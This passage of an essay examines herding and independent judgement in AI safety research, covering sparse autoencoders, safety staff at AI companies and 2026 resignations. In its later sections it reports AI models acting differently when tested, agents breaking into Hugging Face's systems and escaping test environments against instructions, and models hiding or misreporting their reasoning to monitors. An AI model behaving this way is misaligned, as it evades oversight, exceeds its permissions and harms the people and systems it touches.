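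But these people mostly made errors that many others shared, which does very little damage to a reputation in Scharfstein and Stein's model. They were also established commentators, whose reputations could survive a mistake more easily than that of a junior researcher applying for a first grant. In March 2025, Todd was accused of believing company hype when he forecast a shorter timeline than most, and his forecast turned out to be too cautious. A less established forecaster might have moved closer to the consensus after such criticism, and readers could not tell this from the published forecasts.

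## The turn in interpretability research

Sparse autoencoders became one of the most popular tools in interpretability research, then lost much of their standing. Researchers can test a tool like this within months, while nobody can yet check who is right about AGI. The people involved also left a better record of their reasons than forecasters usually do.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. A language model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers, called activations. Each number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so people can't simply read them off. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each list as a mixture of a few of them. If h is the list of activations, D the dictionary and z the amount of each pattern in the mixture (mostly zero), the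 autoencoder tries to make

h ≈ b + Dz,

where b is a constant. During training it minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty for using many patterns at once. These patterns are the features that researchers hope to name. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparse mixtures. Whether the features are the right ones is a separate question, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*.

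### Growth without a test

In 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential demonstration of sparse autoencoders on a small language model. By April 2024 the Google DeepMind team's two main goals were to apply sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study how they worked. Anthropic's monthly research updates had inspired the team to publish its own. In 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models.

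*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a survey of active research agendas, estimated that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers were working on sparse coding, as the approach is also known, and more than 100 on mechanistic interpretability as a whole. These figures are rough because the survey's compilers spent only about an hour on each agenda. Paper counts are no more reliable. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found 23 publications on mechanistic interpretability in 2024 and only isolated ones between 2010 and 2022, but its search missed papers that did not use that phrase.

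Each release made the next project easier. Google DeepMind published a set of trained autoencoders called Gemma Scope, and a website called Neuronpedia let anyone type in a sentence and see which features activated. A student with little computing power could start work immediately.

Some people voiced doubts openly. In a December 2023 debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic said the field seemed very far from producing anything useful, even though the first results of this kind had been somewhat encouraging. In mid-2024 Neel Nanda told a group of safety researchers that many top teams were focused on sparse autoencoders. He found them very promising, but said they had "yet to conclusively prove themselves" against simpler methods on a real task (*How the AI safety technical landscape has changed*).

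His own team was not yet running that comparison. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would make the tool useful. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

By early 2025 the popularity of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had become an argument for them. A new paper had found that SAEs fitted to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, could score about as well on an automated test of interpretability as SAEs fitted to trained networks. In the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a self-described outsider asked how seriously to take this result. The outsider thought that half of mechanistic interpretability was SAEs and wrote, "it seems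 unlikely to me that so many talented people went astray".

The replies relied on technical points instead. Many features in a random network respond to a single word, and such features are the easiest to describe in an automated test, so similar scores could hide large differences in quality. The outsider may have been right to discount the paper, but the number of researchers was a poor reason to do so, because few of them had checked whether the tool beat simpler methods.

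### What the negative results tested

The Google DeepMind team reasoned that if a tool would eventually help with hard problems, it should already make something new possible. The team tested the tool on recognising harmful requests to a chatbot and compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a property directly in the activations.

Smith and colleagues had expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental quirks of the training data. They trained the detectors on 4,046 requests, some disguised with tricks to get around a model's safeguards, and tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources, with tricks they had held back from training.

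The linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single feature could not learn the training examples. With about 20 features it learned them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. The features did help the researchers notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as brackets at the end.

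In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels describe a broader comparison across 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline came from a newspaper's front page. For each task, they picked the best of several ordinary methods, then picked again with autoencoder-based detectors included to see whether the result improved. They repeated this with very little data, mislabelled examples, unbalanced classes and test data unlike the training data. The autoencoders gave no advantage in any of these conditions.

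Apparent successes kept disappearing. The detectors' share of wins rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent when they could use features from a whole text instead of only its last word. The share fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary methods could also use the whole text. Kantamneni and Engels wrote that this was discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

Other projects had reported poor results on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. A calculation shows why Smith and colleagues could reasonably wait for several such results before changing course. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that sparse autoencoders are a big step forward. If they are, they lose to a simple rival method on a given task 60 per cent of the time, and if they are not, 90 per cent of the time. One loss lowers the researcher's estimate to 50 per cent, but four independent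 losses lower it to 23 per cent. If the two detection studies count as one because they shared authors, the estimate still falls to 31 per cent.

### Was the comparison fair?

A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post argued that even an ideal autoencoder might have done worse than an ordinary classifier. Kantamneni and Engels had examined the same layer of the network for every task, and the model might not represent the relevant concept there in a simple form. Some concepts might also consist of many small features, and the detectors could use at most 128, while an ordinary classifier can combine many weak clues. One person who replied agreed that the results mattered little to anyone who wanted only to discover unexpected features, but had hoped the tool would be more broadly useful.

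Another interpretability researcher raised a related objection to Google DeepMind's test, arguing that it was really about whether detectors generalise better when they rely on a few meaningful concepts. If they don't, perfect features would not help, and the result should lower confidence in interpretability for this kind of task rather than in sparse autoencoders specifically.

One finding is hard to explain this way. The Google DeepMind team also trained an ordinary linear probe, with no limit on the number of features, on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. It too did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests than a probe trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably lost relevant information. An ideal autoencoder would lose none, so the existing ones evidently fell some way short.

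Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and found that much of the disagreement about the usefulness of autoencoders came from differences in the task and in the method they were compared with. In one test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language, a simple method scored 84.5 and its autoencoder counterpart scored 42.3. But the two methods operated on different layers of the network, so the gap cannot be attributed to the autoencoder alone.

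The objections therefore support the claim that sparse autoencoders are good for exploration, which Google DeepMind accepted anyway. They give less support to the hope that sparse autoencoders would make models easy to understand and control in general, which had justified such a large investment.

### Who had already left

Almost three months before Google DeepMind published its results, Daniel Tan (2024) announced in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* that he was leaving the area. He had spent six months on what he called the "SAE bandwagon." He looked for the part of a small model responsible for refusing requests, found little of interest, and concluded that existing autoencoders might not be good enough to reveal how a model's parts work together. He decided to study how models behave as a whole instead.

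Tan wrote that his pessimism coincided with "a sustained backdrop of broader optimism", which made him feel conflicted. He also gave personal reasons for his move, including a lack of motivation to work on fundamental methods. By early 2025, Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had also shifted some of its effort from studying a network's activations to studying its weights (its permanent connections).

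The critics were not fully independent of one another. Tan had trained under Nanda in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, and Kantamneni and Engels did their study in Nanda's group there. The same circle had also produced much of the work on the tool. *Sparse Coding*, in the 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists 43 papers and posts, and Nanda co-wrote 12 of them.

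That edition estimated that 50 to 100 people were working on sparse coding, more than the year before, although Google DeepMind's team had moved away. Many of the 2025 papers probably came from projects that began in 2024, and some criticised the tool, so this number may lag behind people's opinions. Even so, the estimate does not look like the sudden collapse of a cascade.

### The call to be pragmatic

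When Google DeepMind called on others in December 2025 to take a "pragmatic" approach, its main example came from Anthropic. Anthropic had found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in certain safety tests, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one of which suggested a test. They then subtracted the difference from its activations while it worked, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Years of work on sparse autoencoders had not produced a better method.

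Google DeepMind's team recommended starting from a goal that matters for safety, choosing a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress toward it, and trying the simplest methods first. The team did not call for an end to full reverse-engineering, which it described as "one bet among several", but argued that an additional researcher would probably achieve more on measurable tasks.

The same month, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared simple methods to debugging a program by printing messages, which gives only a few clues at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. He also thought that methods people understood were more likely to keep working on future models.

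As evidence, Gao cited a 2022 study that had needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team had trained new models to be easy to interpret, and had not yet shown that the technique worked on existing ones. Gao also admitted that every current technique scored zero on the strictest tests of understanding. He wrote that researchers were reluctant to use stricter tests because the results would look no more impressive than earlier ones.

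A reader was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were now pursuing different approaches. Gao replied that he was giving only his own opinion, which some of his team might not share.

Estimates of how many people took the pragmatic route are particularly weak. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates 30 to 60 people but lists only three publications, including the Google DeepMind announcement. It names Anthropic's chief executive and the philosopher David Chalmers among its examples of people in the area, though neither works on it full time. The entry appeared only weeks after the announcement, so it probably counts people who were already doing such work under other names.

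The call reached people outside the large companies. In *Competitive AI safety is the loss function*, a newcomer taking a 30-hour training course cited Nanda's suggestion that the field should work on tractable problems and wrote, "I see an opportunity." A 2026 critic, who had been encountering the pragmatic view more often, warned in *The pragmatic interpretability trap* that only work that outperformed simple methods would survive, whether or not it produced understanding.

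Work on sparse autoencoders also continued. More than two dozen of the studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss are dated 2026, though some had appeared earlier as drafts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a paper on how much features change from one training run to the next, presented at a 2026 workshop of a leading machine learning conference. By late 2026 the field had become more varied, and one prominent team had changed direction much more sharply than the rest.

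### Did researchers hide their doubts?

If researchers supported interpretability against their private judgement, an anonymous survey should have found them less enthusiastic than they thought their colleagues were. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a 2024 survey that comes close to this test. About 125 researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, rated several research directions and then predicted how the community would rate them.

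Survey respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations of what models can do, and they accurately predicted their colleagues' enthusiasm for both. The survey could detect a gap between researchers' own views and the views they attributed to colleagues, because it found one on timelines. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly thought their colleagues did. So it is unlikely that many researchers were privately unenthusiastic about interpretability while assuming everyone else was keen.

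The survey is limited evidence about sparse autoencoders because it asked about interpretability in general and took place before most of the comparisons with simpler methods. AE Studio recruited people through forum posts and paid $40 to charity for each response, so respondents were self-selected. An informational cascade is also possible without hidden doubt.

The respondents also thought that the field was not on track to solve alignment, and that existing agendas covered too little of the range of plausible approaches. Yet they preferred some of the busiest agendas. AE Studio suspected that people liked evaluations and interpretability because progress there was tangible and prestigious, but it pursues neglected approaches itself and so has an interest in this conclusion. It used a language model to summarize the written answers. The summary described a small, insular community that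 a few thought leaders influenced too much, but did not include how many people held that view.

CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, asked in its 2026 poll *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* whether deceptive AIs could hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. On a public forum, 84 per cent of voters agreed that they could. A panel of 14 researchers who answered privately was almost evenly split, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. These results seem at first to show a gap between public and private opinion.

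But the two groups consisted of different people, so their answers cannot show whether anyone says different things in public and in private. By one reader's count, about five of the panelists worked mainly on the welfare of animals or digital minds. With so few people and such varied answers, the panel's true average could plausibly lie anywhere from about −1 to +2. The poll also asked about future deceptive AIs, and someone could find the tools useful now but doubt that they would work on those AIs.

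The best evidence against widespread concealment is what people published. Nanda published his reservations when the tool was most popular, and the researchers who tested it were surprised and disappointed when it underperformed. Some teams may have had poor results and moved on without reporting them, but a survey of opinions would miss those results unless it included questions about them.

### Explaining the rise and the decline

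The tool's rise began when Anthropic, a well-informed leader, demonstrated it publicly, and free tools then made it easier to follow. Other groups could read Anthropic's evidence, so this was not strictly a cascade. Yet the early work had one of a cascade's worst effects. People committed to the tool before anyone knew whether it was useful, and the scores they used to track progress did not measure its usefulness, so the number of researchers grew much faster than the evidence. Outsiders who judged the tool by how many researchers used it then counted much the same evidence many times over.

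Reputational herding fits the rise less well. Young researchers could have found it safer to join a popular agenda, and Tan's unease about leaving suggests that others' optimism influenced him somewhat. But he left while others were still joining, even though he had less of a reputation to protect him than the established teams did. His move to another respected mentor reduced the risk, though, and one person's decision is weak evidence.

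A common shock explains most of the decline, because everyone could see the same test results. People who stayed generally wanted something the tests did not measure, such as the full understanding that Gao sought or a way to discover unexpected features. Google DeepMind's suggestion that the whole field had over-invested may also have made it easier for others to leave, because it spread the blame.

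Imitation is a more plausible explanation of what happened after December 2025. A prominent team issued an open invitation, and at least one newcomer cited its leader when choosing a project. Measurable tasks should help people abandon a weak tool sooner, because they will see when it fails. But these tasks compare tools with one another, and cannot show within a few months whether the field should have put more effort into full understanding. On that question, newcomers may again follow the researchers they admire.

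## Working with AI companies and speaking against them

Newcomers to AI safety admire many researchers who work for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These researchers see evidence that outsiders do not, but they could also lose salaries, shares and friendships by speaking against their employers. If that risk kept some of them quiet, the field looked more united behind the companies than it was.

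### How the field moved into the companies

Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, gives a critical history of this move in *What just happened?* (2026). When he joined DeepMind in 2018, few people there took AGI seriously, so early recruits to its safety team had no crowd to follow. The team had trouble recruiting and hired mainly people without a conventional background in machine learning.

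Many more people began working with AI companies later, as language models improved. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They saw it as a first step towards supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, but it also helped turn language models into products. According to Ngo, people who worried about the dangers of AI were deeply involved in the early chatbots of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. They often reasoned that someone else would build these systems anyway, but the people most likely to do so were other safety researchers who reasoned the same way.

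Researchers who changed jobs sometimes took private information with them. Ngo quotes Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* on Geoffrey Irving, who left OpenAI for DeepMind. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times as large as GPT-2, its published language model. He could not say so outright, but he urged his new colleagues to do better, and DeepMind began to build large language models in earnest. His colleagues had to judge the evidence from his confidence, much as people in a cascade judge it from other people's choices, and they judged correctly.

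In April 2026 a researcher claimed that Anthropic now employed the majority of AI safety talent, weighted by skill. On the same measure, the researcher estimated that in 2024 it had employed more than any other organisation but less than half. The researcher attributed the change to Anthropic's commercial success and to departures from OpenAI, and concluded that the AI safety community did not really exist independently of the company.

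One reader called this an exaggeration, because there were plenty of other safety organisations, and suggested the real complaint was that too many of them were friendly to Anthropic. Another found the claim plausible for technical research but wrong for governance, forecasting and work on public opinion.

The researcher didn't give a headcount or say how much weight each person got, and the answer depends on those weights. If Anthropic employed 200 of the field's roughly one thousand people, it would have a majority of the talent only if each of them counted for more than four people elsewhere. The answer also depends on who is counted. One of Ngo's readers guessed that 90 per cent of Anthropic's staff work on making models more capable. Some of them joined because they cared about safety, so including them could multiply the company's share. The claim is best read as one well-placed person's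 impression that Anthropic's share has grown a lot.

The concentration of researchers at one company matters even if they are not a majority, because colleagues do not judge independently. It also leaves outsiders with less evidence. A reader of the April essay pointed out that most of the worrying behaviour does not appear in small models. Companies also publish late or not at all, so an outsider who finds something cannot tell whether it is new.

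### Seeming unable, being punished and deferring

Ngo blames the field's "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" and its habit of assuming good intentions. As a result, people could not find out who else had doubts.

He includes himself. While writing the history, he reread an old post by Adam Shimi about the field's relations with AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did this because he was scared the field would alienate OpenAI. He also says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined the company. He could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from Christiano's time there, but adds that he and most of his colleagues did no better.

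People may keep quiet because they fear looking incompetent, like Ben in the reputation model. They may fear punishment, in which case they are falsifying their preferences, as Kuran put it. Or they may sincerely defer to others and have no doubts to hide. Ngo's history and the replies to it include examples of each.

The clearest example of punishment comes from a reader who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018. If an interviewer asked whether AI could threaten humanity's existence, the staff advised researchers to dismiss the idea as science-fiction alarmism. Anyone who caused a public controversy, whether or not they were right, could expect a stern email or a meeting, and closer monitoring afterwards. Middle managers, not the company's leaders, resisted change, and relaxing the rule took months of internal lobbying.

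The pressure eased as supporting safety work began to improve people's standing within the company. Yet this reader would not say much about DeepMind's distrust of its rivals, explaining, "My comms training and instincts on risk-aversion run too deep even now".

Fear of looking incompetent is more visible among junior researchers. Another reader thought many of them had taken up AI control because Redwood Research worked on it, without understanding Redwood's reasons, and had partly wasted their time. Grants and training programmes expected them to start experiments within days. The reader suspected they were afraid to tell a mentor they wanted to spend six weeks finding out why anyone did this work, although most mentors would have welcomed it. They chose the topic out of deference, but concern about how they would look may have kept them from checking that choice.

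Ngo himself deferred to Sam Altman. He recalls Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that rapid progress towards AGI would be safer because it would leave less unused computing power for a sudden leap later. Ngo says he flinched from the thought that he should no longer take Altman's claims at face value. He changed his mind only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power.

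Ngo's downvote fits none of the three motives neatly. The forum shows a post's score but not who voted, so the vote could not make him look more able or protect him from anyone. He seems to have been defending the field's access to a company he considered important. An anonymous survey, the usual remedy for hidden opinions, might not have revealed his doubts, since he was already acting anonymously.

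Jan Kulveit, a member of a research group in Prague, described a subtler effect in a reply to Ngo. He thinks people's beliefs shift until the course that brings them money or status seems harmless or even helpful, and that they rarely decide to do something harmful for those rewards. If he is right, many people at AI companies would defend their choice as warmly in private as in public, so comparing their public and private statements would reveal little.

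Kulveit's group made the opposite choice in early 2023. Its members discussed giving language models space to write out their reasoning and saw that this would make the models more capable, but they published nothing about it and continued their theoretical work. The group then struggled to keep people and raise money, although its funding has grown since 2026. Kulveit wrote that people get little credit for steps they did not take, so those who hold back tend to go unnoticed.

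Ngo's account of other people's motives is weaker evidence than his account of his own. He says he does not treat people's stated motives as authoritative, so he has to infer the real ones. For example, he contrasted independent researchers who held back risky findings with Dario Amodei, who he believed had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size. He withdrew this inference after readers produced evidence that the paper's release had been delayed by about six months.

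Some people also spoke up inside the companies. A researcher who was at OpenAI at the time replied to Ngo that they had argued against some of the reasoning he criticised, including the claim that letting models look things up online would make them more honest. Doubts like these reached colleagues but not the public.

Concern for their reputation can also lead people to criticize AI companies. Two of Ngo's readers say that having worked at a leading AI company, particularly on making models more capable, badly damages a person's standing in their circle. Someone in that circle might exaggerate their hostility to the companies to fit in, just as a company employee might hide theirs.

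### The case for joining

Researchers may have joined the companies simply because the companies had what the research needed. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising highly capable AI, argued this in reply to Ngo and said he would have made the same choices as Christiano. Researchers have to understand a simple method, such as training on human feedback, before they can tell whether a more elaborate one adds anything.

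Marks also thinks things could have been much worse. Today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and they write much of their reasoning in words people can read. He believes safety work probably contributed to this. Ngo accepts that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of it to luck. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened without the safety researchers.

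Pay is another reason to join AI companies. One researcher who replied to Ngo could probably earn ten times as much by working on AI capabilities. If the companies offer better models, more computing power and higher pay, many people will join them without copying anyone or hiding anything.

Marks thought that independent and government groups such as METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute were much better choices than trying to help a favourite company win, and that some company safety researchers might do well to move to them. He admitted that he publishes less than he used to, partly because his work involves company secrets or has commercial value. He also conceded that people see the effects of what they did more easily than the effects of what they avoided doing, so they tend to overrate the decision to join.

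Ngo also softened his position slightly after a reader showed him that Yudkowsky, a persistent critic of AI companies, had praised an early OpenAI paper on training with human feedback. Ngo said he was now a little more inclined to think the work had been a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

### The autumn of 2026

Ngo's history appeared no later than 28 August 2026. In it, Ngo complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push AI capabilities forward. Within two weeks, two former employees had publicly explained why they left.

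| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support tools for pacing AI development |
| Late August | Joe Benton leaves Anthropic's safety team |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic, and senior colleagues who are staying support him |
| 11 September | Benton explains why he left |
| 23 September | Yoshua Bengio addresses the UN Security Council |
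| 3 October | David Robinson explains why he left OpenAI |
| 8 October | Bengio urges safety-minded staff to leave the companies |
| 24 November | Axios reports that many employees think unreleased models are too dangerous to release |

People inside the companies had been speaking out for years. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety since 2023. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) had described an earlier round of warnings. But Coxon reached far more people; his announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day.

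*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted Coxon's statement in full. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said executives and senior researchers chose their words carefully with the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately".

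The statement contained hardly any new evidence about AI itself. A critic in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had offered no screenshots, emails or specific examples of leaders ignoring warnings. He offered social information instead, a report of what other people thought. Open Magazine's *AI could kill us all* noted that nobody could independently verify his claim about private fears.

Part of the confirmation came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. He replied about 80 minutes after Coxon's post, according to the times encoded in X's post IDs. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

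Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Marks also supported Coxon and said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Senior people may know more, or may feel freer to say what they think. The writer Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had made similar claims before.

### New facts or shared doubts?

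Outsiders such as Newport learned mainly that people inside the companies shared Coxon's fears. Employees can't have learned as much about their colleagues' fears. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that such views were not fringe within the companies, and that many of his former colleagues were terrified. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Employees had also seen from the July letter that more than a thousand others wanted the option of slowing down. Its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

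In Kuran's example, dissent spreads because doubters do not know how many others there are. That does not fit the companies in 2026 well. Employees may instead have learned that they could voice their doubts under their own names and keep their jobs, as Hubinger and Marks did.

Coxon's resignation came after new facts had emerged. During the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Meta reported that their own models had escaped from test environments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face incident began a broader shift in thinking at the AI companies. The article appeared on 10 August, four weeks before the resignation.

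The later critics mostly cited the same incidents. Coxon thought the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a pace. Benton also mentioned the attack, as did Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, told the UN Security Council that AI agents had acted "in unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). This looks like a common shock, although the incidents could also have encouraged people who already had doubts to voice them.

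There is direct evidence that Coxon influenced when Benton spoke out. Benton had already left when Coxon resigned and had planned to write about his decision at some point, but he said that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more straight away.

Robinson criticized the culture at OpenAI, where he had worked for three and a half years. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing systems and then fixing whatever goes wrong guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures. Robinson had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he had seen far more of the evidence than most critics.

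His departure followed reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between his departure and the dismissals. But if sharing opinions is fairly safe and sharing documents is not, the public will hear many warnings and see little of the evidence behind them. That could explain why Coxon produced no screenshots.

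### Why most people stayed

Coxon told *Time* about a kind of fatalism among his colleagues, and he did not think fear of punishment kept them in their jobs. He said they accepted that the race would continue and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought events might well get out of control. Benton similarly said his former colleagues believed that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but that they might take part in enormous harm if they continued.

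Someone in this position can voice their doubts freely without resigning, as Hubinger and Marks did. An employee who resigns alone gives up influence and income and may change nothing, though many resigning at once might slow the race. This resembles the earlier example of ten laboratories that would all gain by changing agenda together, while any one that changed alone would lose.

Bengio (2026) tried to bring that about in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which appealed to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved, which is the shift in beliefs that Kulveit described. He had changed his mind after ChatGPT came out, long before the summer's incidents.

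Bengio acknowledged that there were real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he had founded to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

Leaving could mean giving up money. Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), which makes it hard to believe that money motivated him. But leaving publicly can also bring attention and respect. Kulveit observed that the field admires people who joined a company and then left on principle, and barely notices those who never joined. Memoirs and resignation letters therefore come disproportionately from people who joined, changed their minds and were willing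 to say so, and seldom from those who are content with their jobs or leave quietly.

The November report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on a wider group of more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models.

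Two dozen sources cannot show how common this view is. If the two companies employed 8,000 people in total and only 2 per cent held it, there would still be 160 potential sources, and those who agreed to talk to a reporter would probably be among the most worried. Some of the two dozen sources worked outside the companies.

Unlike Coxon's statement, the report included claims about evidence. The sources said that the strongest internal models were hard or impossible to contain in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. If so, employees were reacting to private signals as well as to one another. In reply, OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

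## Ways to keep independent evidence in use

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the public learned what many insiders feared but little about the evidence they had seen. Anyone judging a field by how much its members agree needs that evidence too. Most proposals for keeping it in use require few resources, but each addresses a particular cause of convergence, and some do harm in the wrong circumstances.

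### Publishing evidence and naming sources

The direct remedy for an informational cascade is to publish evidence along with choices. In the binary model, this would make late laboratories almost certain to choose correctly. But writing up evidence takes time, which is partly why Open Philanthropy stopped doing it for every grant.

A simpler version needs only one extra number. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), the sequel to *The problem of graceful deference*, recommends that people who change a probability because of others' opinions also state the probability they held before. Cedar, which adopted the method despite a failed test, would then report both its final estimate of 57 per cent and the 30 per cent that its own test alone suggested. The next laboratory would know that Cedar's test had failed, and if its own test also failed, it would reject the method and end the cascade.

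Publication can backfire at the start of a research area, when one weak announcement may start a cascade. It can also backfire in Zollman's model, where everyone hears the same unlucky result and gives up. Reasons can mislead people in a way that raw results do not. One of Clarke's readers pointed out that when somebody says AI is a certain number of years away for technical reasons, listeners may trust the speaker while thinking they are judging the reasons. Listeners also hear a filtered set of arguments, because people tend to repeat the ones that support their conclusion.

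Clarke proposed that people who have not formed their own view of timelines should say whom they are deferring to. In one sample answer, the speaker relied on Ajeya Cotra because she seemed to have thought about the question more than anyone else. Another person might say that they had spent 30 minutes putting their own numbers into someone else's model. Clarke also suggested asking anyone who offers a forecast how they arrived at it.

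Saying whose view one is deferring to mainly prevents double counting. As *The problem of graceful deference* argues, listeners can then respond to "Yudkowsky thinks X" instead of "everyone thinks X", and can check whether Yudkowsky does think it. The essay's author suspects that the people around Yudkowsky put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI, because they deferred to him without saying so.

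In some communities, anyone who makes a claim has to defend it in debate or give it up. People who are only trusting someone else can do neither, so they have a reason to hide their deference. The sequel suggests that they refer critics to the person they trust and say what would make them stop trusting that person. Others should accept this as a respectable answer, and expect people whom many others follow to be more willing to debate.

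The evidence on whether people would do this is discouraging. Another of Clarke's readers spent a year asking people whose timelines they were relying on and mostly got no answer. A mentor to many newcomers to AI safety, who also wrote the two essays, never found a way to make them see that they were adopting a consensus when they asked established experts what to work on.

Openly deferring to someone else also adds no evidence. If a hundred people truthfully say that they follow the same forecaster, the field knows that it has only one forecast, but someone still has to do the work of forming a second. According to the sequel, this is rarely worthwhile for one person acting alone, although the group would benefit if one member did it.

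### Collecting views before discussion

Estimize is a website where professional analysts, amateurs and students forecast company earnings. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Da and Huang tracked how much public information each user looked at before forecasting. The more users looked at, the less weight they gave to their own private information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the average forecast became less accurate.

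According to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the average forecast on the forecasting site Estimize beat the Wall Street consensus nearly 57 per cent of the time when users could see each other's forecasts, and 64 per cent of the time when they could not. Users might have looked at others' forecasts mainly for companies that were hard to predict, so the researchers Da and Huang also had the site hide others' forecasts for randomly selected shares and users. The experiments confirmed the result. Estimize began hiding forecasts from all users in November 2015.

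Both effects follow from averaging. In the earlier example, ten forecasters made independent errors of typically six years, and their average was typically wrong by 1.9 years. If the other nine see the first forecast and move halfway towards it, each of them will typically be wrong by 4.2 years instead of six. But their average with the first forecast will typically be wrong by 3.4 years, because the first forecaster's error now has more than half the weight in the average.

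Researchers can form independent judgments and still learn from one another. If ten researchers write down their forecasts before seeing the average, each of them can use that average, and it will be more accurate than an average of forecasts that influenced one another. Conferences already ask reviewers to write their reviews before discussing a paper, and a funder or laboratory could ask for written views before a strategy meeting.

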